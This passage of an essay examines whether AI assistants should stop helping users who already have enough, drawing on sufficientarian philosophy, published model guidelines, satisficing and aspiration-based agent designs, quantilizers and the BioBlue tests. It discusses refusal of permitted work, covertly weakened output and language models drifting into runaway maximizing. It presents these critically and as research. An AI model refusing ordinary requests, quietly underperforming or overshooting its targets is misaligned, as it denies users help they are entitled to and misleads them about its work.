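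A sufficiency threshold doesn't imply an upper limit of this kind. Timmer distinguishes a level that people should have from a level that they should not exceed. Saying that everyone should have at least $2,400 a month leaves open whether anyone may have $6,000, so someone could defend that minimum and still oppose every upper limit.

Hickey accepts that a person can in principle hold one view without the other, but he thinks this is a mistake. A limit would let sufficientarians answer Casal without objecting to every inequality. In his example, the difference between incomes of $60,000 and $65,000 may not matter, while the difference between someone barely over the threshold at $15,000 and someone on $1 million does. A limit also helps identify who should pay, which sufficientarians tend to discuss less than what people are owed.

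Hickey also tries out a stronger argument, that scarcity commits sufficientarians to some limit on how much anyone can have. Suppose ten people share 30 units and each is entitled to 2. If nine of them receive their 2 units, the tenth can have at most 12. That is a limit, but it depends on the supply. With 300 units it would be 282, although the threshold would still be 2. Hickey grants that limits derived in this way may not be the ones Robeyns had in mind. They also don't imply that anyone should stop at 2.

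So a designer who wants the assistant to refuse people who have too much has to argue for a second, higher threshold. Helen would probably be below it. The investor might be above it, but that doesn't settle whether his software should enforce the limit. Governments can tax him under laws he can contest. If his assistant refuses to help, he pays for another one.

### Wanting more

Helen has a strong case for getting the AI's help. A human career coach would take her on without asking whether she needed the money. The $2,400 threshold is somebody else's judgement about what is enough, and it leaves out her father's care home and whatever else she hopes to do. If she spends her life chasing pay rises, she will bear the consequences. Her employer will come to the meeting with salary data and perhaps an AI of its own. If her assistant refuses to help, the $600 stays with the firm, and there is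 no reason to think the firm will give it to anyone who is short of money.

A refusal would also encourage users to lie or withhold information. Helen could say that the letter was for a friend or disconnect the account that holds her savings, and the assistant would then have less information about her when she did need help.

The best case for holding back rests on how many people an AI serves. Suppose ten accountants share a fixed pool of $3,000 a month for pay rises, or $300 each. If only Helen has a good coach, she might get $600, leaving the others about $267 each. If the same assistant coaches all ten, they each get $300 again, despite all their preparation. If one of the others is a trainee on $2,200 who needs $200 more to reach the threshold, $267 is still enough. But if the pool were only $2,000, Helen's $600 would leave each of the others about $156 instead of $200, and the assistant's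 help would have kept the trainee below the threshold.

Weekly news of what her rivals earn could also unsettle a contented Helen, as daily job suggestions could have unsettled Ines.

These arguments apply mostly to what the assistant does unprompted. If it raises the subject of pay itself, it can't cite Helen's wish for more as justification, because she may not have one. Once she asks for help, it can, and it needs a more specific reason to refuse than that she has enough. The effect on the trainee is such a reason if the assistant knows about the pool, which it usually won't. A shortage of computing time is a reason to make her wait. If she wanted to invent a rival offer, the dishonesty would be a reason to decline that part, but it would be an equally good reason if she were poor.

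A designer who accepts this would have the assistant stop searching for ways to enrich people who already have enough, unless they ask. The assistant would still answer their requests fully and mention valuable things it happens to find, but it would help people below the threshold first when there isn't enough time for everyone. This rule is much milder than "stop" suggests, though it still differs from maximizing, which would have the assistant keep searching without being asked.

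### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two leading AI developers publish long descriptions of how they want their models to treat users. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced one of them, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, in January. In the constitution, Anthropic asks its model Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters within her own life and to give weight to her long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. If Claude disagrees with how she wants a task done, it can voice its concerns but should generally do the task her way.

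The constitution's guidance on helpfulness sets no level of income, opportunity or security at which help ends. Anthropic thinks something is lost when Claude is unhelpful, even when caution justifies it, so by default Claude should help Helen prepare for her pay review. The restraint Anthropic asks for concerns the user's relationship with Claude. Claude shouldn't encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in Helen's interest, and her reliance is acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. She could endorse relying on Claude for every pay review, however much she earned.

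One of Anthropic's examples resembles the pension case. When a user asks Claude to fix a bug and it notices others, it should point them out because the user probably wants the whole program to work, but it doesn't necessarily need to fix them.

A business that builds a service on Claude could add its own stopping rule. Anthropic lets such businesses restrict what Claude helps with if there is plausibly a legitimate reason, and a public agency that wanted to keep its budget for people in need would have one. Claude should still tell Helen that it can't help with her salary there, so that she can look elsewhere. If the service only gives her lower priority, Claude could write her letter later or tell her that it is writing a shorter one, but it shouldn't give her a deliberately weak letter while implying that it is its best work.

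OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec* (2025), whose October 2025 edition listed deploying models that empower developers and users among the company's goals. OpenAI reorganized the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, which Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm reduction, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, and that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new edition.

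None of the rules these outlets describe sets anything like a level of means at which help ends, though the full document might contain one. Several of the examples bear on users like Helen. In one that Infobae describes, the model compares job offers using a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours. It has to state that assumption and let her correct it. A model that followed this example wouldn't assume that the best-paid offer was the best one or silently assume that she had enough money.

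The new edition also allows the model some initiative. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the model should check with the user when she might not endorse her request on reflection, or when a new opportunity she might want comes up.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a model booking a business trip to London. The model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and must stay within them even if exceeding them might serve the user better. These limits restrict what the model may do on the user's behalf and are unrelated to how well off she already is.

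The closest thing to a stopping rule in Clubic's account is one that a user sets for himself. He has asked the model to keep him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later he wants a chocolate fondant. The model checks once whether he is making an exception and places the order if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it doesn't check. Helen could similarly set a threshold for her own income by telling her assistant that $6,000 is enough and asking it to remind her the next time she wants to seek a rise.

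## Building an agent that stops

If Helen tells her assistant that $6,000 a month is enough, its designers still need a decision procedure that treats that amount as enough. The oldest candidate is satisficing, which Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, described in two papers in 1955 and 1956. He thought people rarely have the time or information to find the best option, so they set an aspiration level and take something that reaches it. Someone selling a house can set an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it, without estimating the most any buyer would pay.

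### Why "at least enough" doesn't stop an agent

The house seller stops because offers arrive one at a time and waiting is a nuisance. Her standard doesn't make her stop, since a much higher offer would meet it too. This matters when a program can compare thousands of plans before acting. If Ines's assistant must choose a plan that brings her at least $2,400 a month, it may choose the front-desk job at $2,450, the post across town at $2,900, or a scheme to make her as rich as possible. If its planning software generates the highest-paying plans first, it will behave like a maximizer.

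Telling the assistant to make *sure* that Ines has enough is worse. Suppose it maximizes its confidence that her savings have reached $4,800. Cash it can't see and bills that haven't cleared cause errors in its estimate of her savings, which follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $200. At an estimated $4,800 it is 50 percent confident, at $5,000 it is 84 percent confident, at $5,200 about 98 percent, and at $5,400 about 99.9 percent. Another $200 always adds a little confidence, so the assistant never finishes. With this aim, it would also recommend gambles like Leila's cleaning business.

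The designers can fix the first of these problems by specifying how much confidence is enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) describes a learning rule of this kind by Paul Reverdy and colleagues. The designer sets the level that an option must reach and the risk of error to tolerate. The agent stops exploring once it is confident enough that its chosen option meets that level. With a tolerated risk of 5 percent, Ines's assistant would stop at an estimated $5,130.

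This rule determines when the assistant stops, but not how large its last step can be. Suppose it is 60 percent confident that she has enough, and one plan would add $300 to her savings while another would add $50,000. Either plan would raise its confidence above 95 percent and end the task, so the designers also need the assistant to prefer plans that add roughly what is missing.

### Aiming at a target

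One way to do this is to replace "at least" with a target that the agent can overshoot or fall short of. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes such an agent. Jobst Heitzig, who later developed a measure of human power with Potham, is a co-author. The agent has no reward to maximize. Instead, its designers choose one or more quantities, such as money saved, and set a target, called an aspiration, for the expected total, which is the average over everything that might happen.

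The agent needs a model of its surroundings that lists the situations it could be in, the actions it could take in each, and the probability of each possible result. With one quantity and one target value, it works roughly as follows.

1. Starting from the end of the task and working backwards, it computes the lowest and highest expected totals that it could still reach from each situation.
2. In its current situation, it gives each action a target. This is the current target if the action keeps that within reach, and otherwise the nearest total that the action allows.
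3. If an action can meet the current target by itself, the agent can simply take it. Otherwise it picks one action that would fall short and one that would overshoot, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average come out right.
4. It acts, observes the result, and sets a target for its new situation. If the action's target was 40 percent of the way up the range that the action left open, the new target is 40 percent of the way up the new range.

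Suppose the agent has a target of 18 and two possible actions, worth 10 and 30. The first falls short by 8 and the second overshoots by 12. The agent takes the first with probability 12/(8 + 12) = 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18.

For example, suppose that an action leaves every total from 10 to 30 within reach, and the agent's target is 18, which is 40 percent of the way up that range. Half the time, the agent can then reach any total from 0 to 20, and half the time it can reach any total from 20 to 40. It sets its new target 40 percent of the way up the new range, at 8 in the first case and 28 in the second, so the average is still 18.

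A much cruder agent could hit the same average by tossing a weighted coin at the start, then either maximizing or minimizing for the whole task. With Ines's savings, it would either make her as rich as possible or empty her account. Dima and colleagues' agent uses intermediate actions where it can, and can usually avoid both extremes. They prove that it meets its target if the target is within reach at the start and the model of the world is correct. The proof also assumes that the task ends and that no situation occurs twice, so designers would have to divide years of service to a user into separate tasks.

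### When the average is right and people are short

If 18 is a threshold, the mixture of 10 and 30 is a bad way to reach it. Each user has a 60 percent chance of ending up with 10 and a 40 percent chance of ending up with 30. The average is 18, but among a thousand users about 600 would each fall short by 8, for a total shortfall of about 4,800. An assistant that always took the action worth 30 would leave nobody short. It would overshoot by 12 every time, but a stopping rule allows that when the only alternative is a shortfall of 8.

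An average is enough for some jobs. A canteen that needs 18 sacks of potatoes a week can store the surplus from a good week and use it in a bad one. But Ines can't pay her rent from another user's surplus, so an average across users doesn't show whether she has enough.

Passing on the target adds to the problem, because the agent lowers its target after bad luck and raises it after good luck. In the example, an unlucky user's target drops to 8, although the agent could still get her to 18, while a lucky user's target rises to 28. Under a sufficiency rule, the agent would keep aiming at 18 for the unlucky user and accept 20 for the lucky one, the lowest total still possible. Everyone would have enough, but the average would be 19, which would be a failure by the aspiration agent's standard.

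An agent with an exact target also has as much reason to get rid of an excess as to close a gap. If Ines's aunt left her $5,000, an agent aiming for savings of exactly $4,800 might book her an expensive holiday. The prohibition on making users worse off, which designers already need to stop an assistant from waiving Helen's raise, would rule out the worst of this. Designers could also have the agent count only what it adds itself, so that an inheritance doesn't move it away from its target.

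One helpful feature of Dima and colleagues' design is that the target can be a range. Suppose there is a third action worth 19. An agent that starts from this action with a target of exactly 18 still has to mix it with the action worth 10, choosing the action worth 19 eight times out of nine. With a range from 17 to 20, it can take the action worth 19 every time, which also satisfies a threshold of 18. A range from 18 to 20 would allow this too. But if the only available actions are worth 10 and 30, neither falls within these ranges, and the agent has to mix them. A range from 18 to 30 would let it take the action worth 30 every time but wouldn't require this, since a mixture that averages 18 would also meet the target.

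The target can also be the probability of an event, which is more useful for a stopping rule. The designers score an outcome 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total is the event's probability. They could require at least a 95 percent chance that the user ends with 18 or more. If one action leaves the user with 10 and the other with 30, the agent would have to take the second at least 95 percent of the time. The designers could also require the probability of a second event, such as the user falling into new debt, to stay below 1 percent.

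This comes much closer to securing enough for each person, but it only makes that outcome likely. A 95 percent requirement allows 50 people in a thousand to end up short, even when the agent could have helped all of them without giving anything up. If the designers demand 100 percent, there may be no plan that meets the requirement, since an employer can always go bankrupt. Without such a plan, the guarantee no longer applies. The designers would do better to require the highest probability they think the agent can reach, and to have it take the safer action whenever doing so has no drawback.

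### Three means at once

The agent can have a target for each of Ines's three thresholds. For two quantities, Dima and colleagues have the agent find three complete plans of action whose expected results form a triangle around a point in the target area. The agent then tracks its position in the triangle as the task unfolds. Three quantities require four plans, whose expected results form a pyramid. For Ines, the target area might be a box with income between $2,400 and $2,600, job openings between 10 and 14, and savings between $4,800 and $5,400.

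The agent never adds the quantities together, so it can't offset too few openings with extra income unless the designers have drawn the target area to allow this. It therefore doesn't stop just because an average of the three looks fine.

But not every idea of enough fits into such an area, because the area has to be convex, which means that if two results are acceptable, everything on a straight line between them is too. Suppose the designers accept either $2,400 a month with three months' savings or $2,000 a month with a year's savings. The halfway point is $2,200 with seven and a half months' savings, which doesn't fully meet either combination. The designers would have to accept it anyway or give the agent one of the two combinations as its target.

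A target area also leaves the agent some freedom, since many actions may be compatible with it. Dima and colleagues suggest using this freedom for safety, for example by favouring actions that have predictable results, resemble what people usually do, or avoid situations in which a malfunction could cause chaos. They recommend that the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely, because maximizing any of these criteria could bring back the problems they want to avoid. They argue that a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way, whereas an optimizer may pick an action precisely because it is unusual.

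### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor had used the same idea in *Quantilizers* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the plans that human job advisers recommend. It ranks the actions by how well they are likely to work and picks one at random from, say, the best 10 percent.

This limits the harm that a mistake in the ranking can cause. Suppose that one in a thousand of the advisers' plans would ruin the client in a way the ranking doesn't detect. Even if all of these plans rank in the best 10 percent, they make up only one in a hundred of the plans there. In general, an agent that samples from the best 10 percent is at most ten times as likely as the advisers to do something harmful. A maximizer has no such limit, because it chooses the top-ranked plan every time, even if that plan is ruinous.

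A tenfold limit is less reassuring for an assistant that makes many decisions. Across a hundred decisions, the advisers in the example would have about a 10 percent chance of recommending at least one ruinous plan, while the quantilizer's chance could be as high as 63 percent. The designers can lower the quantilizer's risk by sampling from the best half instead of the best tenth, but then the typical plan will be less effective.

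Quantilizing controls how hard an agent tries, but not when it stops. Once Ines has reached all her thresholds, the top 10 percent of the advisers' plans for raising her income will still include the job across town. If the agent instead ranks plans by how much of her shortfall they close, all harmless plans tie once the shortfall is zero, and the agent may pick any of them. A quantilizer could help an assistant choose how to close a gap, but the assistant would need a separate rule for when to stop.

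### Experiments with simulated agents

Dima and colleagues' published experiments test whether their method is practical to compute. The hardest step to compute is finding the plans that enclose the target. They generated random decision trees with ten steps, two actions at each step and two possible results of each action, which gives about a million endings. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities, n, from one to eight. The agent always had to try fewer than 2n + 1 candidate plans on average. With Ines's three means, that would be fewer than seven.

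This is encouraging, because the cost could have grown much faster. But the experiments use small artificial worlds whose exact probabilities the agent knows. These worlds don't include people with rent to pay or a threshold to reach, so we can't tell from the experiments whether an assistant of this kind would leave its users with enough.

Shinriki and colleagues studied a simpler agent that has to learn how good its options are. Each option gives a reward of 1 or 0, with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know. To score an option, the agent subtracts the aspiration level from the option's average reward so far, then multiplies the result by the option's share of past tries. It chooses the option with the highest score.

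Suppose the agent has tried option A 80 times with an average of 0.7, and option B 20 times with an average of 0.8. With an aspiration level of 0.6, A scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The agent stays with A, which is good enough and more familiar, although B may well be better. With a level of 0.9, A scores −0.16 and B scores −0.02, so the agent tries B. The same formula therefore makes the agent stay with an acceptable option when it has one and explore when it doesn't.

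When no option can reach the aspiration level, the agent never settles on one. Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options whose payout probabilities they drew at random. They measured regret, the total an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. With an aspiration level of 1, which practically no option could meet, regret kept rising at a constant rate.

They then let the agent lower its level as evidence came in. Suppose the best option has averaged 0.7 and the only other one has averaged 0.5. After ten tries of the weaker option, the agent lowers its level from 1 to about 0.84, since the weaker option might still be better. After fifty tries, it lowers the level to about 0.70 and mostly stops exploring. In the simulations, this version had much lower regret than the one with a fixed level. Shinriki and colleagues have no proof that this is the best way to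 adjust the level, and they tested it only on options whose payouts never change.

An assistant helping Volacu's Brian, who can't reach a well-being of 20 whatever he receives, would be in the same position as the agent with the unreachable level. It would keep bringing him training courses and job advertisements, including ones he had already tried. Lowering the assistant's aspiration would prevent this. But the threshold also defines what Brian is supposed to have, and a developer shouldn't be able to declare that he has enough because its assistant has no other way to help him. The designers can keep a fixed threshold and a separate working target that the assistant may lower. Brian's record would then show that he is still below the threshold and that the assistant can't help him further, which might lead a person to look at his case.

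Simon also thought that aspirations fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and rise when such options are easy to find. An assistant that copied the rise would raise Ines's threshold whenever it found her a job quickly, and would never stop.

The simulations leave out the case that matters most for a stopping rule, in which the level is modest and several options meet it. In the runs with a reachable level, Shinriki and colleagues set the level halfway between the best and second-best options. Only the best option could then satisfy the agent, so satisficing amounted to maximizing. Regret would also be the wrong measure for Ines's assistant, because it counts every month she spends at $2,450 instead of $2,900 as a loss.

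### Language models with targets to hold

Ines's assistant would probably be a language model, and nobody programs an aspiration into a language model in the way that Dima and colleagues describe. Its designers would have to tell it the target in words and hope that it complies. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested how well this works.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, text-only tasks based on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar within a healthy range. At each step, the model read how far a quantity was from its target and decided how much to add. Random changes then moved the quantity up or down. The model also received a reward, which fell whenever the quantity was too high or too low. They ran each model ten times on each task, for 100 steps per run.

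Both models largely succeeded when they had one quantity to control, but with two they often began well and then kept adding to a quantity that was already far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini had overshot the second target by 301 units after 30 steps. It then added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time and was 10,984 above the target. In another run it kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began adding three or four units at a time to the second one, which ended 227 too high.

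The failures varied. For a long stretch of one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku added either 0 or 7 units to each quantity, whatever the size of the gap. The paper reports that the models neglected one quantity while they maximized the other. The research team's blog post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta), says this happened only sometimes. The blog post's account fits the published excerpts better. In the run where one quantity ended almost 11,000 units too high, the other stayed within about ten units of its target in all the steps shown.

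In a third task, the model had to divide up to ten units a step between two goods, each of which became less valuable as the model collected more of it. Without a hint, both models frequently put everything into one good. An explicit hint to balance the two helped considerably, but not always. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini began with an even split, shifted one unit a step towards the second good, and by step 6 was giving it all ten, as it still was at step 100.

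Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models fall back on maximizing when a task becomes confusing or, more simply, that they start to continue the pattern of their own recent actions. A series like 15, 20, 25 looks more like a continued pattern than an attempt to get as much as possible, although the experiments can't separate the two. The paper gives no failure rates, and some runs went well to the end. Much more capable models have appeared since and may do better, but someone would have to repeat the tests to find out.

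The results suggest testing an assistant with several targets and over many steps before it serves anyone like Ines. A short trial with one target would have made both models look reliable. The failures appeared with two targets, often only after dozens of successful steps. Ines's assistant has three targets and may work for her for years.

### More power for everyone, and no ceiling

Heitzig and Potham's robot has an objective that favours people with little power, but it has no target. It is milder than a strict maximizer because it picks better actions more often than worse ones without always picking the best. However, its objective keeps rising as people gain power.

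As a simplified example, suppose each person scores −1/*k*, where *k* is the number of outcomes she can reliably choose among, and the agent adds up everyone's scores.

| Change in a person's options | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| From 2 to 4 | 0.25 |
| From 10 to 20 | 0.05 |
| From 100 to 200 | 0.005 |

Doubling the options of someone who has two options counts 50 times as much as doubling the options of someone who has 100. If the agent can help only one of them, it will usually help the person with two. It still has a reason to help the person with 100 when it can do so without neglecting anyone, and this would be true however many options that person had.

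This way, the designers don't have to defend a threshold, nobody drops from full priority to none, and the score determines whom to help first. The person with two options also isn't left with a 60 percent chance of still having only two just because the average is on target. But any mistake in the measure keeps affecting the agent's choices for as long as it runs. If the measure counts ten nearly identical night shifts as ten options, the agent can go on finding night shifts. Such mistakes had little chance to appear in Heitzig and Potham's small test grid.

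A designer could cap the score by counting no more than, say, 16 options for anyone, aiming for both fairness and a stopping point. But once everyone has 16 options, the capped score makes the agent indifferent between doing nothing and rearranging a user's whole life in a way that leaves her with at least 16. To make the agent stop, the designer has to add a small penalty for acting, so that doing nothing scores higher. If the agent is unsure how many options people have, it will still add more as a precaution until the penalty outweighs the extra confidence.

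### An off switch outside the model

None of these designs is enough on its own, but a designer could combine parts of them. A few lines of ordinary code can decide when to stop. The code can compare Ines's income, openings and savings with their thresholds, allow for measurement error, and remove the language model's permission to look for jobs on its own initiative when all three are high enough. The model then can't send another application unless she asks, whatever pattern it has fallen into. While any of the three is still too low, the model could propose plans, and the program could discard any that would add far more than is missing when a smaller one would do.

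The assistant also has to decide when to start again. Suppose Ines's monthly pay at the front desk averages $2,450, with a standard deviation of $80 because her tips vary. It will fall below $2,400 in about 27 percent of months, and each time the assistant would reopen its job search and close it a few weeks later. Thermostats avoid this problem by switching the heating on at a lower temperature than the one at which they switch it off. If the assistant stopped at $2,400 and started again only below $2,300, it would reopen the search by mistake in about 3 percent of months. But a user whose pay settled at $2,350 would get no help unless she asked for it, so the designers might also have the assistant restart the search after three months in a row below $2,400.

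Finally, the assistant may have started things that continue after it stops. Unless somebody cancels Ines's monthly transfer into savings, the bank will make an eleventh payment of $400 and then a twelfth. Job alerts and any other software the assistant set up for her will also keep running. When the assistant stops, it should list these for her and ask which she wants to keep.
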